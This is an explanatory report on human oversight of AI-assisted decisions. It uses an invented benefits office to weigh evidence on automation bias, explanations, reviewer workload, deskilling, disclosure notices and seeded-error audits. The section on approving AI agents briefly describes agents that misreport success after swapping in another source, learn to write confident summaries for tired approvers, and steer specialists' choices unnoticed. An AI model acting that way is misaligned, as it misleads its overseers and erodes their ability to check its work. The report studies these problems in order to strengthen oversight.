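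Reviewers probably learn more from practice than from a talk. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who met a system's errors in training became better at spotting them later. The benefits office could give new caseworkers old files with wrong recommendations and tell them afterwards which errors they missed. There is less evidence that general warnings help. In the European hiring and lending experiment, professionals followed a biased model as readily as a fair one despite a warning. Awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 of the AI Act mentions, is therefore weak protection by itself.

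If a reviewer gives her judgement before seeing the AI's score, the score can't anchor that judgement. But this doesn't guarantee a better result. In all seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians gave their own diagnosis first, and in four of them the final decisions were still worse than the AI's. A person who commits to an answer early may defend it even when it's wrong.

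A forced pause makes people think about the case before they make the final decision. Sterz and colleagues report that this partly counters anchoring, though people like the system less. A 30-second pause on each of 40 letters takes up 20 minutes of a caseworker's day, and that time is wasted if she doesn't open the file.

Showing uncertainty is less well supported by evidence than its reputation suggests. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation. They caught 37.5% when it gave only a number for how likely it was to be right, which still left more than 60% undetected. The differences among the four kinds of support tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). In August 2026 the researchers revised the paper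 and concluded that no single strategy works everywhere.

An office can also hide the recommendations most likely to mislead. The knee researchers estimated the effect of withholding the AI's diagnosis on 16 of the 200 scans. Misleading events would fall from 132 to 77, while corrections would fall only from 833 to 806. Total mistakes would fall by much less, from 290 to 265. The researchers chose the 16 scans using the same readings they used to estimate the benefit, which tends to overstate it, and nobody repeated the readings to check. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores the same idea as a way to protect patient groups for whom a model is less accurate. Withholding increased missed diagnoses in another test, so an office should count each kind of error separately before adopting it.

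### Explanations that can be checked

Two careful experiments give conflicting evidence on whether explanations solve the problem. Many people expect them to, because a reviewer who knows why the model recommended a refusal should be able to see when the reason is bad.

The better-known warning comes from *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment led from Harvard Business School. Its 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 real proposals for a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw a pass or fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. On objective criteria, the rationale did not significantly change how often evaluators followed the AI. On subjective criteria, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when the recommendation came with a rationale, and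 experts were as susceptible as everyone else.

More deference isn't necessarily worse, and it is hard to say who was right on a subjective criterion. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the researchers have since concluded that explained recommendations may lead to worse decisions than unexplained ones, judged against an expert panel. GPT-4's rationales were also plausible text produced to accompany the recommendation, not a report of how it had reached its answer, and it could produce such text for a bad recommendation too.

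In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found a benefit with a different kind of explanation. Workers at a Siemens factory inspected pictures of electronic products for defects, and 113 American radiologists looked for lesions on chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score, and a random half also saw a heatmap marking the areas of the image that had most influenced it. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of bad items a person identifies and the share of good items they clear.

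| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, heatmaps helped people both accept good advice and reject bad advice. The radiologists improved only because they accepted more good advice, and they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes than colleagues without heatmaps. If an office keeps a reviewer specifically to catch errors, this kind of explanation could raise accuracy while weakening that safeguard.

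In an experiment on medical images, explanations did little to offset a biased model's effect on clinicians' accuracy. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were 61.7% accurate with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% accurate when explanations were added, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The most likely reason for the difference is how easily the reviewer can check the explanation. A factory worker who sees a red patch over a missing component can compare it with the reference picture beside it, but an evaluator who reads that a proposal "lacks a compelling vision" has nothing to compare it with. For a disability claim, "the hospital letter of 3 March, page 2, gives a walking distance of 200 metres" is useful because the caseworker can open the letter, whereas "the overall picture suggests moderate impairment" mainly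 makes the score sound more convincing. Explanations for claimants have a different purpose, which is to show them what to challenge.

### What a caseworker can read in the time

In most of these experiments, nearly all the evidence was in a single image, which can be reviewed much more quickly than a benefits file. Radiologists in the X-ray study took about 11 seconds per image, and the knee clinicians' average fell from 14.0 seconds to 9.4 with the AI.

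Suppose a file has 15 pages of 400 words, and a caseworker reads 240 words a minute. Reading it takes 25 minutes, and deciding and recording the reasons takes five more. The office receives 40 claims a day, and each caseworker has 6 hours 40 minutes for files. If one sixth of the time always goes on deciding and recording, the number of staff determines how much of each file anyone reads:

| Staffing | Claims per person per hour | Time per claim | What she can read |
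|---|---|---|---|
| Three caseworkers | 2 | 30 minutes | All 15 pages |
| Two caseworkers | 3 | 20 minutes | 10 pages |
| One caseworker | 6 | 10 minutes | 5 pages |
| Forty letters approved in ten minutes | 240 | 15 seconds | 50 words |

If a caseworker has time to read only five pages of a fifteen-page file, and the fact that contradicts the model is equally likely to be on any page, she will miss it two times in three, however sceptical and well trained she is. When a manager cuts the team from three caseworkers to one, the one who remains has about a third of the time for each file, and no change to the screen will make up for that. She would do better to read a third of the files in full, chosen by a referral rule, than to read a third of every file.

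Remedies also take time. Reading a 200-word explanation for each of 40 claims takes 33 minutes a day, before anyone checks the explanations against the files. In the eye-tracking study, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds when the AI had marked nothing to 34 seconds when it had marked four or more places. The office should add this time to the allowance for each case instead of taking it from the time reviewers have to read the file.

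### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer who has the authority, the file and the time can still gradually lose the ability to judge a claim without help. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible polyps, which doctors then used in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

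Critics reasonably objected that patients were not randomly assigned to the before and after periods, so the two groups may have differed. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations including those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Three months seems a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to a prompt and searched less actively when it was missing. That would still harm patients, but it would probably be easier to reverse. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them work without it.

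Mitchell and colleagues collect wider signs of skill loss, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is very different from assessing a claim, and the study doesn't show that anyone became a worse reviewer. But having caseworkers decide a sample of claims unaided takes so little extra work that it's worth doing before better evidence arrives, and new caseworkers can learn the job that way before they first see a score.

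### Approving the work of agents

All these difficulties increase when the reviewer oversees an AI agent. She is often also its user, so she wants the task finished but must judge whether each step is safe. The material she reviews is long and scattered among the agent's plan, written reasoning, tool choices and messages exchanged with other software. If the agent in the benefits office takes 12 steps per claim and logs 300 words for each step, the log takes 15 minutes to read. Reading forty logs a day would take ten hours, which is half the time the three caseworkers have for files, and that doesn't include reading the medical reports.

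People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Those shortcuts fail when the agent departs from the plan, or reports success after replacing a source it couldn't reach with another. There may also be a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, an agent trained on their approvals will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

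Agents can also steer decisions that have no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI coding agent and a data set, and asked them for a policy recommendation. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Asked later to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. A caseworker's written reasons are therefore poor evidence that she reached her own view, unless she recorded that view before seeing the agent's.

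Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

| Group | Example | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Before approving, the reviewer answers "what evidence would change your mind?" | People answer by rote if it appears too often |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all its changes together | A long batch can hide one bad change |
| Behavioural monitoring | Managers look for review times that fall while approvals stay constant | It is a form of workplace surveillance |
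| Training and exercises | Reviewers practise the task without AI | Practice takes time from the queue |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | More staff |
| Role design | The person approving the output doesn't benefit from its approval | Small teams may have nobody independent |

This is a position paper, and much of the support for these measures comes from work on other kinds of automation. The measures can also conflict. If the benefits office attached a ten-second question to each of 480 approvals a day, staff would spend 80 minutes on the questions and would soon click through them. Asking the question only for the 15 payments, refusals and changes of bank details that need a person would take two and a half minutes. The office therefore has to reduce the number of approvals before friction can help.

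Machine checks can further reduce the reviewer's work by handling what needs no judgement, such as whether the name and date of birth on a hospital record match the claim. The approval screen can then show the reviewer the few documents the decision depends on, with the original one click away. Reviewers may not like this design. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people prefer systems that leave them over-reliant, so an office that chose its approval screen by staff satisfaction could remove the parts that made staff think.

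## Telling the public what the machine can and cannot do

A claimant who receives a refusal letter doesn't know whether the caseworker read fifteen pages or fifty words, how often the model is wrong about people like her, or whether an appeal could change anything. The office should know all of this, and it has to decide before launch how much to tell claimants. "Transparency" can mean disclosing any of five things.

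| What the office can disclose | What the claimant can do with it |
|---|---|
| That it uses AI | Ask questions, and use legal rights that depend on knowing |
| How accurate the system is | Judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble |
| How it reached this result | Find a wrong or missing fact |
| Who checks the system | Know whom to persuade and what that person can change |
| Which side effects are known | Watch for a problem that may affect her |

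An office can disclose which AI systems it uses without explaining how it uses them. Canada's government publishes a register of its AI systems, but *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) finds that the register gives affected people little insight into how officials decide, where they have discretion, or how to challenge harm.

### Trust, calibrated trust and behaviour

Most experiments on disclosure measure how much people say they trust a system or the organisation behind it. A higher score isn't always better, because a claimant with a valid claim gains nothing by trusting a wrongful refusal. Calibrated trust would show in people's behaviour, with those who have valid claims appealing refusals and most others accepting them.

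Suppose the benefits office refuses 2,700 claims in a year, 110 of them wrongly. It sends one notice to half the claimants and a different notice to the other half.

| | Notice A | Notice B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 55 | 55 |
| Appeals against them | 15 | 30 |
| Correct refusals | 1,295 | 1,295 |
| Appeals against them | 135 | 140 |
| Average stated trust, out of 7 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

Notice B is better because twice as many people with valid claims appeal after reading it, while appeals from people without valid claims hardly change. But people also trust the office less after reading notice B, so an office that only surveyed its claimants would choose notice A.

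### Disclosing that the office uses AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people and found that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning he used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording did not prevent the loss of trust, even when it included an assurance that a person had reviewed the AI's output.

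Other experiments had similar results. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a written message and found an "AI penalty" whether AI had written it alone or helped a person write it. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* attributes this loss of trust to a feeling that work done with AI is less typical, committed and authentic.

Those reasons fit a cover letter better than a benefit decision. Few claimants care whether a refusal is authentic, though many would like to think that someone put effort into it. Lower trust may also be more accurate. Disclosure corrected a mistake if students had assumed that the professor read every essay himself.

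Hiding AI use is also risky, because trust fell furthest when a third party exposed it. Schilke and Reimann conclude in their own account, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), that openness may be the better policy. Openness is almost certainly better for a public office, because staff, courts and journalists can all reveal what software it uses, and the law often requires disclosure.

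The amount of detail in an AI disclosure may affect readers' trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Puttur Venkatraj, Kusters and colleagues (2026) gave 40 readers news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust was about the same with one line as with no disclosure, but lower with the detailed version. Forty readers are too few to settle how long a government notice should be.

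### Disclosing how often the system is wrong

An office may fear that admitting errors will drive people away. A 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, which popularized the term "algorithm aversion", gave that fear some support. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, became less willing to use it, even if they had also watched it outperform a person. Sele and Chugunova (2024) note in *Putting a human in the loop* that, in the same work, people who had not seen the algorithm perform were either indifferent to it or preferred it.

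People seem less put off by reading a model's error rate than by watching it make a mistake. Sele and Chugunova asked 292 people in Switzerland, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test, on a scale of 0 to 100. Participants could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and they knew that each was off by 15 to 20 points on average. They chose the model 66% of the time.

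Algorithm aversion persists, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured a rate of 45.1% among 1,592 members of the public and 44.4% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials. The paper measured aversion indirectly and recommends that future experiments let people override the advice openly.

Claimants are unlikely to learn the error rate from experience. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one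 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one.

The first of these experiments used American undergraduates, and chatting about physics is very different from claiming a benefit. But a claimant has even less to learn from, because she receives one decision instead of five and may never find out whether it was correct. If the office doesn't publish its error rate, she has no good way to estimate it.

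A general warning that the system "may be inaccurate" is a poor substitute for telling people what it can and cannot do. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested disclaimers in different positions on 52 people and found no significant difference in how much they said the disclaimer had influenced them. Bold disclaimers averaged 3.40 out of 5, and texts with no disclaimer averaged 3.12. Because participants reported being influenced by a warning that wasn't there, the result casts doubt on the measure as well as on the warnings.

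The office also has to choose which error rate to publish. Its improved model gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, so the office could truthfully advertise it as "95% accurate". But suppose 350 of those errors are among the 3,000 claims the model recommends refusing. Caseworkers reverse 300 of these recommendations, 240 correctly and 60 wrongly. Of the 2,700 refusals that remain, 110 are wrong.

| Group | Wrong decisions | Wrong per 100 |
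|---|---|---|
| All the model's recommendations | 500 of 10,000 | 5 |
| The model's recommended refusals | 350 of 3,000 | 12 |
| Refusals after a caseworker's review | 110 of 2,700 | 4 |

A claimant who has been refused needs the figure for refusals, because it describes decisions like hers. Writing "4 in every 100 refusals" instead of "95% accurate" makes clear which decisions the figure covers. If the office often misjudges her illness, she also needs the figure for that illness.

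### Explaining how the office reached the result

Explaining a public decision seems to increase trust more than giving people access to the algorithm. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested both with two imagined cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation had the larger effect, which partly extended to trust in the human decision-maker. The effects varied between the two cases, so they may not apply to every kind of decision.

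*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China. Explanation again increased trust, but access also mattered, and the effects were larger when officials had more discretion. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the result as mixed.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* used a mock version of a system that the Dutch police operate. In a representative survey experiment with 717 people, explaining the procedure, the reasons or both increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second survey, of 1,005 people, tested specific instructions on how people could get the result they wanted, and the paper concludes that explanations in any form strengthen trust. This should worry an office as well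 as please it, because if every kind of explanation raises trust, rising trust can't show that an explanation was good.

Respondents in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) strongly preferred personal explanations of why they had failed and how they could improve, and believed employers had a duty to provide them. However, research reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) found that general information about ethical AI barely changed citizens' trust, which depended more on their existing attitudes to privacy, government and AI.

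More explanation can also reduce trust. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied 103 people in an online course who graded their own essays and then received a grade from other students, adjusted by an algorithm. He randomly gave each person one of three explanations and measured their trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

| What the learner saw | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
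|---|---|---|
| The grade, in one sentence | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| The grade, and how the algorithm corrects for harsh or careless graders | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| All of that, plus each original grade and its adjustment | 3.89 | 2.77 |

With the middle explanation, disappointed learners trusted the system as much as the others did. The extra figures removed that benefit, perhaps because they confused people or drew attention back to the disappointing grade. The six groups averaged only 17 people, so the exact results are uncertain. The middle explanation also presented the algorithm as a fix for unfair grading, and Kizilcec did not test whether learners could tell when their grades really were unfair.

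### When explanations hide mistakes

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reports a much larger experiment that did test whether people could tell good decisions from bad ones. In it, 8,860 UK adults imagined themselves as the applicant in five credit applications and decided whether to accept or challenge the algorithm's decision on each. Three of the five decisions were wrong.

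Each person saw one of four explanations, chosen at random. The simplest listed the data available about the applicant, where each item came from and how it compared with past applicants' data. The fullest added how much weight the algorithm gave each factor and the exact rule it had applied.

| | Data overview | Full explanation with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the five decisions correctly | 82% | 75% |
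| Challenged a refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 92% |
| Challenged a refusal that relied too heavily on one fact | 77% | 59% |
| Challenged a refusal that ignored a relevant fact | 51% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | 76% |
| Thought the information sufficient | 62% | 78% |

People who saw the rule were more satisfied and more confident, but they caught fewer mistakes. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of asking whether the rule made sense. In the hardest case, the algorithm had refused somebody with an income of £280,000 because its rule did not include income. The extra information may also have made errors harder to find.

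The applications were imaginary, and "wrong" meant wrong according to a simplified model of who would miss a payment. Every participant received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a data overview is better than no explanation. The experiment is still good evidence against judging a notice by how much people like it, and it suggests that the office should begin by giving the facts it used.

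### Disclosing side effects

A system can have side effects even when its decisions are correct. If the benefits model refers unusual claims to caseworkers, people with rare illnesses may wait longer for money. If it counts hospital visits, claimants may feel pressure to attend appointments that do them no good. The office should tell people about a side effect when they can do something about it, such as ask for an urgent payment during a long wait.

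Disclosure can also have side effects. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) found that when people learned an algorithm's score of them, their behaviour moved towards the score even though it was fundamentally wrong. A claimant who reads that she scored 12 out of 100 might similarly conclude that her case is hopeless and stop collecting evidence. Applying their finding to a benefits office is a guess, but the risk is a reason to put the facts behind the decision in her letter and provide the score on request.

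### Telling people that a person checks

Naomi Aoki ran an online experiment in Japan, published in 2021 and announced in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, on public trust in AI that prepares nursing care plans. People trusted the AI more when they were told that humans would stay in the decision loop. The assurance alone was enough to raise trust, even though respondents had no way to check what those humans would do.

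People who use an algorithm also like to keep some control. In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that participants were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Sele and Chugunova used the same prediction task to test how this control affects accuracy. Their participants chose an estimate from either the model or another person, and only some of them could change it before submitting it.

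| | Could not adjust | Could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over another person | 66% | 73% |
| Average error, in points | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Average confidence in the prediction, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |

Adding a person in the loop made the algorithm more popular but the predictions slightly worse, while participants became more confident. Participants changed 63% of the algorithm's estimates, so they weren't rubber-stamping them. But they changed the least accurate quarter less often than the rest (60% versus 64%) and by smaller amounts.

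This result calls for caution because the participants had only the nine facts about each pupil that the model had, so they could not know about something like a broken leg. The largest errors probably concerned pupils whose results didn't match their profiles, and the participants could not have seen that on the screen. A caseworker who can phone the claimant is better placed to discover such exceptions. The loss of accuracy was also small, and the participants were mainly young people with no training in the task.

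### Whether oversight creates unwarranted trust

Most people in that experiment thought a human should almost always monitor algorithms that make important decisions. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains the appeal of oversight with two imaginary hospitals that use the same software to plan treatment. One uses the plans automatically, while the other has doctors review them. Patients may prefer the second because they expect a doctor to catch mistakes, consider their circumstances, explain the plan and answer for it. They may also think a doctor is easier to persuade than a computer.

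Each of those beliefs can be false. The doctor may approve every plan, be unable to explain them, or lack the authority to change them. If patients trust the second hospital more anyway, the doctor's involvement has raised trust without making treatment safer. Similarly, telling a claimant that "a caseworker reviewed your claim" could discourage an appeal even when the caseworker had only 15 seconds to review it.

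A defender of oversight can reply that acceptance has value of its own. If people refuse to use a good system without a reviewer, its accuracy helps nobody. Sele and Chugunova's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose 66 people in 100 use an algorithm with an average error of 17.4 points, and 73 would use it if they could adjust it, with an average error of 18.0. Everyone else uses some other method with an average error of x. The adjustable version gives better results overall when:

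73 × 18.0 + 27x < 66 × 17.4 + 34x

This holds when x is above about 23.7, so the extra users justify the lost accuracy only if the alternative is a good deal worse than the algorithm. In the actual experiment the alternative was equally accurate, so higher uptake brought no gain. Claimants usually don't choose how the office decides their claims, so their acceptance matters mainly because people who distrust an office may not apply.

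Being heard is a stronger reason to accept human oversight, provided that the officer really listens. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that their participants may have knowingly preferred human oversight even if it made decisions somewhat less accurate. An office can check whether people's acceptance is earned by telling them exactly what the reviewer does and how often she changes a decision. If they are still content, their trust doesn't depend on a mistake about her role.

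### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the conflict between these findings comes from what participants compared. Schilke and Reimann's participants compared someone who disclosed AI use with someone who didn't mention it. Participants in Zurich compared a model with an equally accurate stranger. A person could reasonably distrust a professor who uses AI for grading and still prefer a model to a stranger's guess.

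The effect of an explanation can also depend on the outcome. In Kizilcec's course, the explanation made a clear difference only to learners who had received a disappointing grade. An office that tests its notice only on people whose claims it has granted could wrongly conclude that the wording makes no difference.

People have different expectations of an AI system before they read anything about it. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments relied heavily on the AI at first and lost trust only when they saw that it was wrong, so feedback had a lot of room to lower it. Someone who already distrusts the benefits office will probably trust its AI less from the start. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a study in Thailand in which trust in government AI depended largely on trust in the government itself.

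The stakes in these studies were usually low. Participants in Zurich could earn at most 15 francs for a good prediction, while a refused claimant may lose her home. Grimmelikhuijsen's cases sound more serious, but no real visa was at stake in his experiments. His two cases also differed in how much discretion the official had, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of higher stakes.

### A notice for the benefits office

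The following notice is for a refusal in the invented office, where the model recommends and a caseworker decides. It takes about a minute to read.

> We have refused your claim because you must be unable to walk more than 50 metres to qualify, and the hospital letter of 3 March, page 2, gives your walking distance as 200 metres. We used your claim form, two medical reports and your earnings record. The enclosed list shows what we took from each. Please tell us if anything is wrong, missing or out of date. A computer program read these papers and recommended a refusal. A caseworker with the power to grant your claim then read your whole file and made the decision. Last year our caseworkers granted 10 of every 100 claims that the program recommended refusing. We investigated a sample of last year's refusals again and found that about 4 in every 100 should have been grants. For illnesses that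 change from day to day, the figure was about 12 in every 100. The program can also mistake a gap in medical records for good health. If either could apply to you, please tell us when you appeal. You can appeal free of charge within one month, by phone, by post or online, and you do not need to know how the program works. You can speak to the appeals officer, who took no part in this decision and can change it. Last year 300 people appealed and 60 won.

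The evidence supports some of these lines much better than others.

| Part of the notice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The reason for this refusal | Grimmelikhuijsen and Fang and colleagues found that explanations raise trust; whether this one helps claimants spot errors needs testing |
| The list of facts used | Belton and colleagues found that people given a data overview judged decisions best overall |
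| The program's part in the decision | Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure costs trust but exposure costs more |
| The caseworker's powers | Aoki found that people value the assurance; adding how often caseworkers disagree is a judgement |
| Error rates | Jones and colleagues show why people need outside information about accuracy; giving it as a count per 100 is a judgement |
| Weak spots | A judgement, based on what claimants could act on |
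| The appeal | A judgement, based on the need to correct mistakes and hear people |

The notice leaves out the model's score and decision rule because of the findings of Bauer and Gill, and of Belton and colleagues. The office should still give the score and rule to anyone who asks, and the law may require a fuller explanation of how it used that person's data.

Every figure has to come from the office's own checks. If 200 of the 2,700 refusals were for illnesses that vary, a random sample of 600 refusals would contain only about 44 of them, so investigators should deliberately examine more. The line about the caseworker also has to be true. If she has ten minutes and reads five of fifteen pages, the office can't write that she read the whole file. It should either write what she did or give her enough time to read all of it.

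Before sending the notice to claimants, the office can show it to members of the public along with a set of old claims, some of them wrongly refused, and ask which decisions they would challenge. The group should include people who read slowly, have little experience of official letters or need a translation. If they challenge the correct refusals as often as the wrong ones, the notice needs more work, even if they say it is clear.

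## Monitoring the reviewers and reducing their role

The office can write an honest notice only if it keeps collecting figures after launch, and the easiest figures to collect are the least informative. Sign-off logs and override rates show little about whether caseworkers are correcting the model's errors. Suppose the model errs on 50 of 1,000 claims and caseworkers override it on 20, a rate of 2%. The final decisions would contain 30 errors if every override were correct, but 70 if every override were harmful.

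A high agreement rate is just as ambiguous. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. If VioGén was right 95% of the time, officers who overrode only its mistakes would produce that figure, but so would officers who changed one recommendation in 20 at random. Managers can also distort the rate. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

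### Planting known errors

An office can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in their work. The EDPS describes a version used in security screening, Threat Image Projection, which inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends the technique for keeping reviewers alert but cites no catch rates.

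The benefits office could take 50 old claims that it has investigated in full, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and put them in the queue. If caseworkers catch 30, the catch rate is 60%. For a rate p measured on n seeded errors, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives the 95% interval, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here the interval is about 46% to 72%, so the caseworkers may be missing anywhere from just over a quarter to just over half of the errors. If they catch 36 of 50 the next quarter, the 12-point improvement could easily be due to chance. With 200 seeded errors and the same 60% catch rate, the interval narrows to 53% to 67%. Results for individual caseworkers are much less precise. The interval for a caseworker who catches 10 of her 17 errors is 36% to 78%, which is too wide to use in a staff appraisal.

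As with overrides, the overall rate can hide a difference between groups of claimants. Suppose the 50 seeded errors are split evenly between physical and psychiatric illness, and caseworkers catch 20 of the 25 physical illness errors but only 10 of the 25 psychiatric ones. The overall rate is still 60%, but the gap of 40 percentage points between the groups is too large to attribute to chance.

A reviewer who rejects every recommendation would catch all 50 errors, so the office should also plant correct recommendations and count how many she overturns. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the model's own past mistakes are the best source. Almost anyone will notice the wrong name on a form, but a misreading of a consultant's letter is much harder to spot.

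### Side effects of planting errors

Seeding deceives staff, so the office should tell caseworkers that it plants errors, without saying where, and agree beforehand how it will use the results. If it disciplines caseworkers over the results, they will learn to look for planted claims instead of judging real ones.

To protect claimants, software must intercept a planted claim after the caseworker decides, so that no letter or payment goes out, and the office should remove names from old medical records. The office also has to plan for conscientious caseworkers who try to phone a claimant who doesn't exist. Unless a colleague answers as the claimant, the test measures only how well caseworkers read files and misses one of the main things a person can add, which is talking to the claimant.

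Planting 50 wrong and 50 right recommendations takes about 50 hours of reading, during which real claimants wait. Adding those 100 files to 1,000 real claims with 50 errors also raises the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers see from 5% to about 9%. That may keep them alert, but the test could then overstate how well they perform when errors are rarer, and extra suspicion could cause harmful overrides on real claims. Planting only a few files, spread over the year, limits both problems.

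### Second decisions, time, appeals and colleagues

Real claims can supply evidence without deception. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential second review, in which one person checks another's decision, from a parallel one, in which two people decide without knowing each other's answer. Parallel review is better for monitoring because the second reviewer has no answer to defer to. For the same reason, she shouldn't see the model's recommendation.

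Suppose the office has two people read each of 200 randomly chosen claims, and only the first reader sees the model's recommendation. The first readers agree with the model on 190 claims, and the second readers agree on 170. That gap suggests that the recommendation influences people, although the influence may be good. If the two readers disagree on 24 claims, investigators can establish the right answer for each. They should also investigate some claims on which both readers agree, because two people can misunderstand the same rule.

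Time spent per case can show that a caseworker didn't read a file, but not that she did. A caseworker who approves a refusal in three minutes can't have read a file that takes 25 minutes to read, but one who takes half an hour may have been doing something else. Records of which documents she opened help a little. Once managers set a minimum time, however, staff can meet it by leaving a file open.

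The office should sort successful appeals by why they succeeded. If 60 of 300 appeals succeed, 20% is not the reviewers' error rate, because people choose whether to appeal and the appealed cases are not a random sample of decisions. An appeal won on a page already in the file points to a reviewer's mistake, but one won on a new hospital letter may not.

Comparing reviewers is fair only if the office assigns claims at random. If two caseworkers each decide 500 randomly assigned claims and one refuses 20% while the other refuses 35%, at least about 75 people in every 500 would have received a different decision from the other caseworker. The comparison doesn't show which caseworker is right, so the next step is to investigate claims from both.

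The EDPS advises sampling more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and covering different groups of people. An office that does this must weight the results before it estimates an overall error rate, because the difficult cases will otherwise make the system look worse than it is.

### Making such tests compulsory

An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was a draft, proposed that regulators require randomised trials of human oversight. The trials would be part of the conformity assessment, which checks a high-risk system against the law's requirements before it goes on the market. The article argued that if oversight couldn't prevent a system's biases, nobody should deploy the system in its current form. It drew on an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds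 of practice.

Article 14 of the Act, as adopted, requires no such trial. A trial would have exposed some bad designs before they reached anyone. But it would test reviewers under the developer's conditions, and an office that allows ten minutes per file instead of 30 would get different results from the same product. It would make more sense to require large organisations to repeat seeded tests with their own staff, using errors that the regulator supplies so that nobody can choose easy ones. Small organisations would need to pool their results, since an employer that makes 60 decisions a year can't plant 50 errors among them.

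### Utah's acne prescriptions

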